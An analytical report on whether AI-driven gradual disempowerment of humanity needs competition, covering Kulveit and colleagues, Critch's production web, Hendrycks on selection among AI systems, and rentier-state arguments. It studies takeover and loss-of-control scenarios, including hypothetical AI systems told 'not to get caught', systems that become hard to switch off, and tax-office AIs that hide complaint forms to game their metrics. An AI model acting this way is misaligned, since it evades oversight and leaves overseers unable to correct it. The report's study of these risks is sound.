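# Would AI gradually disempower humanity without competition among firms and states?

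## The argument, and what it would mean to remove competition

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgement. Firms, ministries and individuals would hand over tasks for reasons that look sensible at the time, and together their choices would leave people with little say in how their societies run. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, unlike in the more familiar AI takeover scenario, where a capable system acts against its makers, usually quite suddenly.

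Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues set out the hypothesis at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025 and published a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. Competition is prominent in their account. They write that decision-makers at every level will soon face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who do not.

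If competition is the only cause of gradual disempowerment, the pressure would end if one company or project had a monopoly on the most capable AI, or if states signed a treaty and kept it. Either may be hard to bring about. If some of the causes operate without competition, a monopoly or treaty would leave those causes in place, and the world would accept the drawbacks of either measure for only part of the benefit.

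Removing competition could cause serious harm. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of situations in which rational actors get stuck in outcomes that none of them wants, considers ending the AI race by merging all transformative AI development into a single global project, either a heavily regulated monopoly or an international consortium. It warns that this might be worse than the race, because the project could hold power permanently and no competitor would remain as a safeguard against misuse. Competition might also end without anyone proposing this as a solution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first actor to develop sufficiently powerful AI could permanently dominate all others.

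### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims. In plain words:

1. People live inside large systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their lives in return. These systems broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep the systems roughly on course: people's deliberate efforts to steer them, and the systems' need for human labour and thought. This need is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
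3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of their grip in both ways, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power buys influence over policy, and policy can bring in more economic power, so trouble in one system can make trouble in the next.
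6. If many systems drift at once, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. The authors call this an existential catastrophe, by which they mean that humanity permanently loses its potential.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that the drift can occur even if every AI system follows the goals its users gave it. Such systems are "aligned" in the ordinary technical sense, meaning that each does what some particular person or body wants. A bank's AI may serve the bank and a ministry's AI may serve the ministry, but that doesn't ensure that the whole arrangement still serves the population.

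Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because of the work of many people, including farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas. Most of them act out of self-interest, and none of them needs to care about her. They serve her because she has money to spend, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. If AI does that work for less, the farms and roads remain, but she loses the wage that made the supply chain serve her.

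For now, the economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of it for more than a century.

### Two ways of steering

People deliberately steer large systems when they vote, choose what to buy, boycott a company, go on strike, give to a cause or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. They also steer culture by teaching, criticising and moderating what others publish. These actions are visible, and most discussion of human control is about them.

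Dependence on people restrains states and culture without anyone intending it. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even a cynical government has a reason to educate its population and keep it reasonably content. A dictator also needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Culture depends on people because ideas and customs have so far survived only in human communities. A belief that ruins the people who hold it has therefore tended to disappear with them. Harmful beliefs can still spread widely, but not indefinitely.

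The two ways are connected. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works because the employer needs the strikers, just as a boycott works because the company needs its customers. The right to vote does not formally depend on the voter's usefulness, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government which no longer depends on its citizens' work would have less to lose by rolling back their rights, much as "rentier" states that live on oil revenue can listen to their citizens less. So when AI removes the dependence, the deliberate acts may remain legal and familiar but become much less effective.

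The state could tax the profits of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might improve the economy, but everything would then depend on the state staying responsive to its citizens. People whose taxes once funded the state would live on its payments, giving it economic leverage over them just as it needed them less.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

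Relative disempowerment could look like a golden age. Output grows quickly, and people share in it through investments or a basic income, while AI systems make a rising share of economic decisions. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians use AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws and eventually to explain existing law. The paper compares human culture in this scenario to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools, wider audiences and closer ties with one another than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the surrounding states.

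In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying goods that only people want. Laws become too complex for any citizen to follow unaided, and officials come to treat human judgement as a source of error or a security risk. The boundary between the two degrees is somewhat blurred. Kulveit and colleagues classify people living like cattle on an industrial farm as an absolute case, though such cattle get food and shelter. Because the cattle cannot secure either for themselves, the better dividing line seems to be whether people can.

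The distinction matters for competition because the two degrees may have different causes. People can be outbid for land only if someone else is bidding, but it is less clear that competition is needed for them to stop making their own decisions.

### Four levels of competition

"Competition" can mean any situation in which an actor that holds back loses ground to one that does not. This definition is useful only if we specify who the actors are, and this debate involves at least four kinds.

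Developers compete to build the most capable AI. A developer that spends an extra six months on checks may lose customers to competitors.

Firms that use AI compete with others in their industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems substantial control, possibly until they can no longer compete at all.

States compete for military and economic strength. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose power relative to one that relies on AI.

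Units within one organisation also compete, which is easy to miss because outsiders see a single body. Departments compete for budgets, and managers compete for promotion. A manager who leaves a task with slower human staff can look worse on paper than a colleague who automated a similar task, even if the organisation has no rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues list ten pressures towards adopting AI, with separate entries for competition between firms and competition between states. In practice, competition occurs at several levels at once. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson tries to construct the most convincing version of its scenario. His version has about twenty leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs that each develop their own AI, and hundreds of other firms that adapt the models and sell them to particular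 markets. Anyone who wanted to remove competition from that world would first have to specify which of these kinds they meant.

### Three cases without it

A *single dominant developer* is one company or project that makes all the most capable AI. It has no rival to race against, but its customers still compete with each other. If two haulage firms buy the same model and one lets it plan every route and handle every dismissal, the other has to consider doing the same. The developer could refuse to sell for certain purposes or take its time over a release, but it also earns its money by selling. States also continue to compete, including for access to the developer.

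*Effective coordination* is an agreement among states that is actually kept, so that no party gains by breaking it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the problem it would address. A country that limits AI to protect its people's influence gives up wealth, and if others do not follow, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose populations have the least say. Under an agreement that holds, each government could restrain its own developers and firms without falling behind its neighbours, but it would not have to. How much the agreement reduces competition among firms depends on its terms. A treaty on military AI, for example, does nothing about rivalry between banks.

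A *single controller* is one authority that no rival at any level can challenge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls this a "singleton" and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent every threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code might, if its adherents favoured one another so consistently that everyone else had reason to join them. A single controller of that kind is close to very tight coordination. The practical difference is that states under a treaty could still break away but would have no reason to, whereas a single controller could stop them.

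A single controller could allow competition beneath it. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Firms might still compete for customers under a world government, just as they do under national ones. But they would compete only with the controller's permission, because it could change the rules or end the competition without losing ground to a rival.

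| Case | Developers | Firms that use AI | States | Units within one organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dominant developer | Competition ends for the most capable AI | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Effective coordination | Ends only if the agreement covers it | Ends only if the agreement covers it | Ends in the fields that the agreement covers | Continues |
| Single controller | Continues only with the controller's permission | Continues only with the controller's permission | Ends | Can continue, even inside the controller |

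The last column changes least because an authority large enough to run the world has to divide its work among parts, which can then compete for its favour.

### A test for each cause

The single controller is the most extreme of the three cases, and perhaps the least likely, but it provides a simple test of any proposed cause of disempowerment, which is whether the cause would still operate with one decision-maker. Suppose one body decides how far AI replaces people everywhere, and nobody can overtake it. A bank that automates its lending only because another bank did so first would then lose its reason to automate, but an official who gives case files to an AI system because reading them is tedious would still have a reason to do so.

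The "one decision-maker" could be a parliament, a junta or a machine rather than one person. A cause can pass the test by operating without rivals and still have little effect. Some causes need rivals to start but not to persist. For example, a firm might dismiss its accountants under pressure from a competitor and, long after the competitor has gone, no longer know how to manage without the software that replaced them.

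Unlike competitors, a single decision-maker can also call a halt without weakening its position. So for any cause that passes the test, there is a further question of whether the decision-maker would notice what was happening and want to stop it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, describes people who "voluntarily grant [AIs] more and more power in a vicious cycle". It is unclear from this wording whether these people have rivals, which is what the test is meant to settle.

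### Who loses control

"Humanity loses control" can mean that all people lose it, including heads of government and owners of AI companies, or that most people lose it to a few, which is usually called concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on power gathering in a small group, and they ask readers to also consider that much of it might effectively pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general. The online essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* addresses the second, narrower outcome. It assumes AI that reliably does what its operators want, and argues that such AI could still gradually remove the need for other people and so produce states that answer to none of their citizens.

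In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition helps to distinguish the outcomes. On their account, control is always relative to someone and to some level of goal, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. They add that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. If all people lost their influence, machines would not necessarily be in charge, and possibly nobody would be.

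Who still has control to lose depends on who the single decision-maker is. Under a world dictatorship, most people have already lost control before AI replaces any workers, and the open question is whether the dictator keeps it. Davidson doubts that leaders would lose control as long as their AI is aligned with them. Under a world republic, everyone starts with a share of control. They could lose it if voters lost control of the officials, or if the officials lost control of the systems that carry out their decisions.

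## Theory: which steps of the argument need competitors

Kulveit and colleagues list ten pressures towards adopting AI, four in the economy, three in culture and three in the state. Only the two on competition, between firms and between states, explicitly involve rivals. It is less clear whether the other eight need rivals, because a pressure can look purely internal but depend on a rival, or look competitive without needing one.

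### The ten pressures

The table applies the single-decision-maker test to each pressure. The verdicts and reasons are this report's, since Kulveit and colleagues do not sort their list this way.

| Pressure | How it leads to adoption | Does it need competitors? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy: competitive pressure | Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that let AI choose investments and suppliers | Yes | Without a rival firm, there is nobody to fall behind |
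| Economy: scalability | Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system costs only computing power, and the copy works without rest | No | A monopolist or a world government saves just as much |
| Economy: governance gaps | Human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, and AI has few equivalents | Not among firms | A monopolist also prefers the cheaper option, but rivalry between states can discourage a government from closing the gap |
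| Economy: anticipatory disinvestment | Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over | No | The expectation is enough, whoever does the automating |
| Culture: supply of social resources | AI offers affection, patience, mentoring and therapy that people struggle to get from one another | No | Users want these things for their own sake |
| Culture: lack of cultural antibodies | People have not yet learned to deal with realistic fake videos, clever propaganda bots and enchanting artificial partners | No, but rivalry makes it worse | Any new technology brings unfamiliar risks, and a race between developers leaves less time to learn about them |
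| Culture: network effects | Once much of social life runs through AI, people who avoid it miss out | It needs other users, who need not be rivals | People can lose touch with friends who have nothing to gain from it |
| State: geopolitical competition | States that rely on people for defence or economic development lose power to states that rely on AI | Yes | A world with one state has no such contest |
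| State: administrative efficiency | AI handles information around the clock, applies policy consistently and may cost less than officials | No | A government without neighbours still has a budget |
| State: enhanced control | An obedient AI system takes no bribes, builds no power base of its own and never refuses an order on principle | No | Rulers want obedient subordinates whether or not other states exist |

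Network effects are the hardest to classify. Someone who refuses to use AI may lose contact with her friends. This somewhat resembles losing to a competitor, but her friends would probably prefer her to join them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the eventual situation to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. That example is ambiguous, since people often hire a lawyer because their opponent has one. A world government that offered its services only through an AI interface would create much the same pressure without any rivalry.

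Enhanced control also requires opponents of a kind, such as officials who might disobey or crowds that might revolt. But keeping human police does not make a ruler lose ground to another ruler who automates the police. The exception would be a regime with two factions, each trying to automate its guards before the other does.

So eight of the ten pressures on the list don't depend on competition. But the list doesn't weight them, so we can't tell how much AI adoption would remain without competition. The two competitive pressures could easily outweigh the other eight. Competition also affects how the other eight operate. Kulveit and colleagues warn that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This applies to an official who likes efficiency as well as to a general who fears an enemy, but it can only be true where someone exists who could displace them.

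Convenience, lower costs and obedience are reasons to adopt AI even without rivals. But most of the penalty for declining AI depends on having rivals, so an authority that has none can stop adopting it without much penalty.

### An older search for a mechanism

Historians and sociologists have debated a version of this problem under the name *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along its own path and reshapes society. The usual objection is that people choose which machines to build and use, so a determinist has to explain why they would keep making the same choice.

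In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner tied the power of machines over society to a particular period, when markets had unleashed technical change but the public bodies that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this account, technological determinism describes market societies at that stage, and we should not expect it to hold equally in societies with stronger means of control.

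In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military as well as economic competition narrows the paths a society can follow, because a society that rejects a sufficiently useful technology risks losing out to one that accepts it. He called this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". Dafoe also argued that determinism is more plausible at some scales than at others. A village may have a real choice about a technology even if, over a century, states as a whole do not. Historical data on states' adoption of technology can test the claim about states.

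*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses a wartime example to show how strong this kind of compulsion could be. Leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons if they give the weapons more freedom, but they are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They might rationally accept the 10% risk, even though losing control could be worse than losing the war. Without an enemy, they would gain nothing by taking the same risk.

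### The production web

The researcher Andrew Critch tells a longer story about competition, with no war in it. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is interested in processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, he catches up, and if different people take the lead, the group still arrives. He argues that an automated economy could move towards human extinction in a similar way, through what he calls the "production web":

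1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into software for managers, who find that it can do almost all of their work, including resolving some conflicts among staff.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry. Companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, which puts pressure on all of them to automate.
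3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. With the help of robotic manufacturers, they form a network that can operate without any input from companies outside it.
4. One company in the network develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
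5. Each company roughly aims to maximise production, but its real objectives lie in large networks of parameters that nobody can interpret. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Consumers get cheap goods in great quantities, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are harming anyone.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the network for their basic needs and cannot stop it.
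7. The companies deplete or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no people are left.

Critch then changes the details. In one variant, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators respond by demanding regular reports on how each company's spending will benefit society. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either follow or lose significance. Every variant ends the same way, and Critch attributes this to the competitive pressure to produce. He compares this pressure to a control loop because it corrects deviations. If one company or country slows down, business moves to the others and the overall trend continues.

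He therefore proposes reducing competitive pressure to a more tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He does not expect this to be enough, and also wants the individual agents to have strong preferences against marginalising people. He considers both measures valuable and "arguably necessary". He acknowledges that someone still has to work out what level of competition would be tolerable in any particular industry.

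If one owner controlled all the companies, some of the steps would be less convincing. Step 2 depends on companies falling behind, and the relaxed regulations depend on countries wanting to attract business from one another. But step 1 doesn't need competition, because managers automate their own jobs when the software makes it easy. A single conglomerate might also find banks slow and lose track of what its software was doing, and once people relied on it for food and water, they would find it as hard to switch off as the web. Critch concedes that a single agency could certainly bring about a faster version of his story, in which factories build more factories across the surface of the Earth. He thinks this is more likely with several agencies, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

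Competition also can't explain by itself why the web ends up harming people. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and fast, and would have no reason to use up their drinking water. The harm comes from the uninterpretable objectives in step 5, which a monopolist could also produce by accident. Competition does explain why nobody stops to check those objectives, which is perhaps its most important role in the argument.

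### A worked example

Numbers make it easier to see what competition does to a decision. The following example is invented and comes from no source.

Ten firms each decide whether to delegate their main decisions to AI. A firm that delegates gains 20 but causes a loss of 100, which all ten firms share equally. Because it bears only 10 of that loss, it is 10 better off than if it had not delegated, whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore delegate, and each gains 20 and loses 100, ending at minus 80. Each would have ended at zero if none had delegated.

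The outcome changes with who decides and how much of the loss they count:

| Who decides | Gain from one delegation | Loss that the decider counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten separate firms | 20 | 10 | Delegate |
| One of four separate firms, if four share the loss | 20 | 25 | Hold back |
| One owner of all ten firms | 20 | 100 | Hold back |
| One owner of all ten who bears, or foresees, only a tenth of the loss | 20 | 10 | Delegate |

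The single owner holds back because she bears the whole loss. If nine tenths of it falls on other people, or if she fails to foresee it, she makes the same choice as the ten competitors. Four firms would also hold back without any agreement, because each bears enough of the damage it causes, so solving the problem does not always take a monopoly. The temptation not to hold back appears only when there are more than five firms.

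An agreement among some of the ten would help a little. Suppose three of them commit to deciding jointly. Each delegation by a member would gain the group 20 and cost it 30, so none of the three delegates. The other seven still delegate, which leaves each member at minus 70 instead of minus 80, and each outsider at minus 50. Any member would gain 10 by secretly breaking the agreement.

So far, competition has only changed which choice is most profitable for each firm, and no firm has gone out of business. An owner who cared enough about the consequences could accept the lower profit. A second channel removes that option. If nine firms delegate and hers does not, they end at minus 70 and hers ends at minus 90. Investors and customers may then leave her for the others, and eventually her firm closes. All the surviving firms delegate, although no owner has changed her mind about whether delegating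 is a good idea.

Kulveit and colleagues mean this second channel when they write about displacement. Unlike the first, it doesn't require a shared loss. A firm could fail for refusing to delegate even if delegation harmed no other firm. Good intentions could in principle overcome the first channel, but not this one. Both channels require rivals, so a single owner who refused to delegate would face neither.

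### A model of layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) formally models the first channel for one kind of loss, lost consumer spending. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but because workers are also customers, their reduced spending lowers the revenue of every firm in the market.

The basic model has one sector, one period and *N* identical firms. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how steeply this difficulty rises. Workers spend part of their income on the sector's products, while owners spend nothing there. Some of the lost wages return through new jobs or public transfers. The remaining loss of spending per automated task is *ℓ*, and the firms share it equally. The firms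 understand all of this perfectly, so any mistake they make together is not due to ignorance.

Each firm then automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, because it counts only its own part of the lost spending. If the firms maximised their joint profit, they would count all of it and automate (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference between the two is the excess automation that competition causes:

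*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

The excess is zero with one firm, half of its maximum with two, and 90% of its maximum with ten. The first rival therefore adds more to the excess than the next thousand combined. The formulas apply as long as neither share reaches 0% or 100%. If *k* is zero, so that every task is equally easy to automate, firms automate either everything or nothing, as in the invented example with *s* = 20 and *ℓ* = 100.

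A monopolist in this model still automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their result with AI that costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers who spend half their income in the sector, and transfers or new jobs that replace 30% of lost income. Under these assumptions, a monopolist would automate half as much as a sector with very many firms, because it would choose the level that is best for the firms together. If AI cost nothing, the same formula implies that a monopolist would automate 65% as much as the competitive sector. Removing competitors would slow automation considerably in either case, but by less as AI got cheaper.

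The monopolist automates less because layoffs reduce its own sales, not because it cares about workers. A planner who also valued workers' income would automate even less, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this difference does not depend on the number of firms. They also point to other economists' explanations of excessive automation that would apply to a single firm. Beraja and Zorzi, for instance, find that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot borrow enough to support themselves while they look for new work. The layoff model isolates the part of the problem that competition causes, so its result of zero excess under monopoly is not a general defence of monopolies.

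*N* counts the firms that use AI, not those that make it, so a single dominant developer would leave *N* unchanged. Such a developer could charge more, which would lower *s* and so reduce automation. But the competitive level and the jointly best level would fall by the same amount, so the excess would stay the same.

Agreements among the firms do not work well in the model. If *M* of the *N* firms decide jointly, their excess automation shrinks to *ℓ*(1 − *M*/*N*)/*k*, which disappears only when every firm takes part. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that every firm would join voluntarily, because a member gains by cheating and the others cannot easily observe how much it has automated. Each firm's contribution to the damage is also too small to be worth a negotiation. Much of the investment is irreversible, so punishing a cheat later does not undo the layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas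 recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms. They warn that automation might move abroad if only one country introduced the tax, so even this solution could need coordination between states.

More capable AI makes the competitive excess larger. If AI also produces more than a worker does, each firm expects to win customers from the others by automating further. Since they all do this, no firm's market share grows.

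The results depend on the model's simplifications, some more than others. If owners spent part of their profits in the sector, each firm would behave as though it had fewer competitors. Excess automation would shrink, but with the illustrative numbers it would disappear only if owners spent all of their profits there. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little instead of too much. The model is also purely theoretical. Its distinctive prediction is that profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people, but by the paper's own account, displacement is not yet large enough for this to be visible.

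They nevertheless conclude that a more realistic model would show a larger problem. This seems too confident, because they also say that retraining and new occupations would reduce the problem over time. Their subject also differs from gradual disempowerment, because a monopolist eventually loses revenue when people spend less but might never lose anything when the public loses influence.

### Selection among AI systems

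The second channel, in which refusers disappear, is a case of selection. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applies the idea to AI systems themselves. He borrows three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: *variation*, meaning that the members of a population differ; *retention*, meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones; and *differential fitness*, meaning that some variants spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers meet all three, since developers copied successful features from one another and users abandoned the browsers that lagged behind.

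AI systems would meet them too. Users adapt systems to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and popular designs get copied. Hendrycks expects this process to favour traits that are bad for people. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies may imitate it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while daily operations have come to depend on another. The second will probably stay in use longer, even if nobody intended this and the system has no wish to survive.

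Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish", meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, extends the term to AI that helps develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control over how the successors work.

Hendrycks writes that selection depends on competition and that unprecedented global coordination could thwart it. He also tells a deliberately optimistic story that he considers highly improbable. In it, an imaginary laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others have little incentive to develop their own. Most advanced AI then reflects the intentions of OpenMind's researchers, who happen to be trustworthy and resistant to the temptations of power.

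It may be too optimistic even if we accept its premises. His three conditions concern differences between AI systems, which can arise with a single developer. OpenMind's customers would still give their systems different goals and restrictions, and would copy whichever versions worked best for them. Unless OpenMind controlled how customers used its product, selection would continue among their versions even if OpenMind supplied the whole world.

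Hendrycks's historical evidence for the role of competition can also be explained without it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a much stronger program from the 2010s, taught itself by playing millions of games, and its reasoning is far harder to follow. Hendrycks attributes this loss of transparency to competition between developers to produce the most impressive systems. But learning from experience also worked better, so a single laboratory that wanted a strong chess program would have had good reason to accept the same loss, though perhaps more slowly.

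Selection can occur without rival firms or states driving it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the case of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers trained later models on data that included these texts. A few lines of prompting can now easily bring out the same personality in other companies' models, and commercial developers usually take steps to prevent this. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating and models could easily reproduce it, not because spreading it gave anyone an advantage. The same loop could arise with a single developer if its old models' output ended up in the training data for its new ones.

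In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unguided evolution might continue to produce complex, intelligent forms while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. He concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. A singleton could enforce such a policy because nobody could escape its rules by moving elsewhere. It could let selection continue but use taxes, bans and subsidies to control which variants spread.

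This solves the problem only if the singleton can recognise the variants it wants. It also assumes that the singleton acts as one body, though it would consist of many people and many AI systems.

### Selection inside one organisation

Hendrycks gives a good example of a government working against itself even though its agencies were doing their jobs. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign to get Americans to eat more cheese, to help dairy farmers. At the same time, the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, and therefore less cheese.

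He finds the same pattern in large companies. The chief executive creates departments to pursue the company's goals, but each department has an interest in its own survival and in making the others depend on it. AI systems that delegate work to other AI systems could reproduce this structure. When a goal is split into parts, the parts may not add up to the original, and the subordinate systems may have goals of their own.

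This is enough for selection to happen under a single controller. For example, a world government's tax office could use forty slightly different AI systems to handle cases, and every year replace the ten that attract the most complaints with copies of the best performers. The office wants fair decisions, but a system can also avoid complaints by making the complaints form hard to find. After a few years most of the forty may do this, even though no official chose it and no foreign tax office forced it on them.

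Hendrycks discusses how Volkswagen passed the emissions test that the US government required by installing software that reduced emissions during the test and let them rise again on the road. Volkswagen had competitors, but the gap between what an authority measures and what it wants does not depend on competition. An authority that allocates all budgets and promotions gives its subordinates a strong reason to exploit that gap.

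Hendrycks says this selection is stronger when AI systems adapt quickly, when there are many varied systems, and when economic or international competition is intense. A single controller removes international competition and can suppress economic competition. The speed of adaptation and the variety of systems remain unless the controller limits them too. The speed could be considerable, since many generations of software can pass during one official's career.

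Unlike a competing firm, the controller can replace systems less often and take years to study each one, because no rival will overtake it in the meantime. It could also require every office to use exactly the same system, which would remove variation and so stop selection between systems. But Hendrycks notes that variety protects a population against shared failures, as when farmers plant several kinds of seed. If all forty tax systems were identical, a fault in one would be a fault in all, and the office would have no different system to compare them with.

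## Theory: how competition can protect people

Several theories hold that rivals have given powerful people a reason to treat everyone else decently. The citizens of a world government would have no other government to compare it with or emigrate to, and their government would have no rival to fear. If these theories are right, a monopoly or a world authority could make disempowerment worse, even though it would also relieve the pressure to automate.

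### Taxes, soldiers and rivals

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's 1990 account of European state-building to explain why states came to serve their citizens. In Tilly's account, European rulers fought one another for centuries, and armies cost more than most rulers could pay from their own estates. They had to get money and men from the population. Force alone worked poorly, since people hid their grain, fled or rebelled, so rulers also bargained, offering protection, courts and sometimes a say in government in return for taxes and recruits. Rulers who raised too little tended to lose territory to those who raised more.

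This account claims that rulers need people because people produce what rulers live on, and that rivalry with other rulers makes the need more urgent. Only the second claim requires competitors, and *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions it, arguing that leaders try to get as many resources as they can however much foreign competition they face, because they always have competitors at home. In this analysis, foreign competition mainly affects the shape of states, making them larger and more centralised in dense systems of states, and larger but looser in sparse ones.

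If this is right, a world government that relied on taxes would still want a productive population, at least while its leaders had to compete with one another for office. A single controller with no rivals, even internal ones, might care less about having one.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. Schooling and political rights made a country's soldiers and workers more effective, which gave it an advantage over countries that withheld them. On this view, competitive pressure did more than moral progress to produce democracy.

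Some of the pressure on rulers came from their own populations. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) attributes the welfare state to fear of revolution. Industrialisation destroyed traditional ways of life and caused widespread upheaval, and he writes that all advanced economies responded with unemployment insurance, pensions, public education and healthcare. A government with no foreign enemies could have feared revolution too.

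### The rentier state and the intelligence curse

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, rather than from taxing its people. It can pay its officials and soldiers whether or not the rest of the population is educated, healthy or employed, and it only has to invest enough to extract the oil and get it to a port. Its people also have less to withhold, because a tax strike costs little to a government that barely collects taxes.

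*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this argument to AI. Drago and Laine assume that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether those in power stay there. Schools, reliable courts and safety nets are good investments because they make the population more productive. Once AI does the work more cheaply, the investment no longer pays. Drago and Laine expect this to affect even jobs that people would prefer humans to do. Most parents may still want a human teacher, for example, but the state has less reason to fund a school if its pupils will never pay much tax.

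Drago and Laine compare AI to coal and oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine. AI takes immense capital to produce, and a few AI companies, chipmakers, energy suppliers and states are likely to control it. They think its effects could be worse than oil's. Oil will run out or lose its market, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. AI, however, keeps improving. Oil states also still need human managers, soldiers and civil servants, whom AI could replace.

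Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on taxing AI companies about as much as these two states depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

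Norway, however, has used its oil income well. Its wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit its institutions, since it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil. They contrast it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has remained very poor despite its minerals. The comparison doesn't seem to prove much, because, as a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the online forum LessWrong, the two countries differ in too many other ways.

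Drago and Laine also cite a closer comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small circle monopolised the oil wealth.

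Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what each ruler feared. All else being equal, they expect oil-rich rulers to keep oil revenue for themselves and a few allies, but a credible threat of revolt can make them spend it on the population. The sultan of Oman, for example, didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he still had to keep them from overthrowing him.

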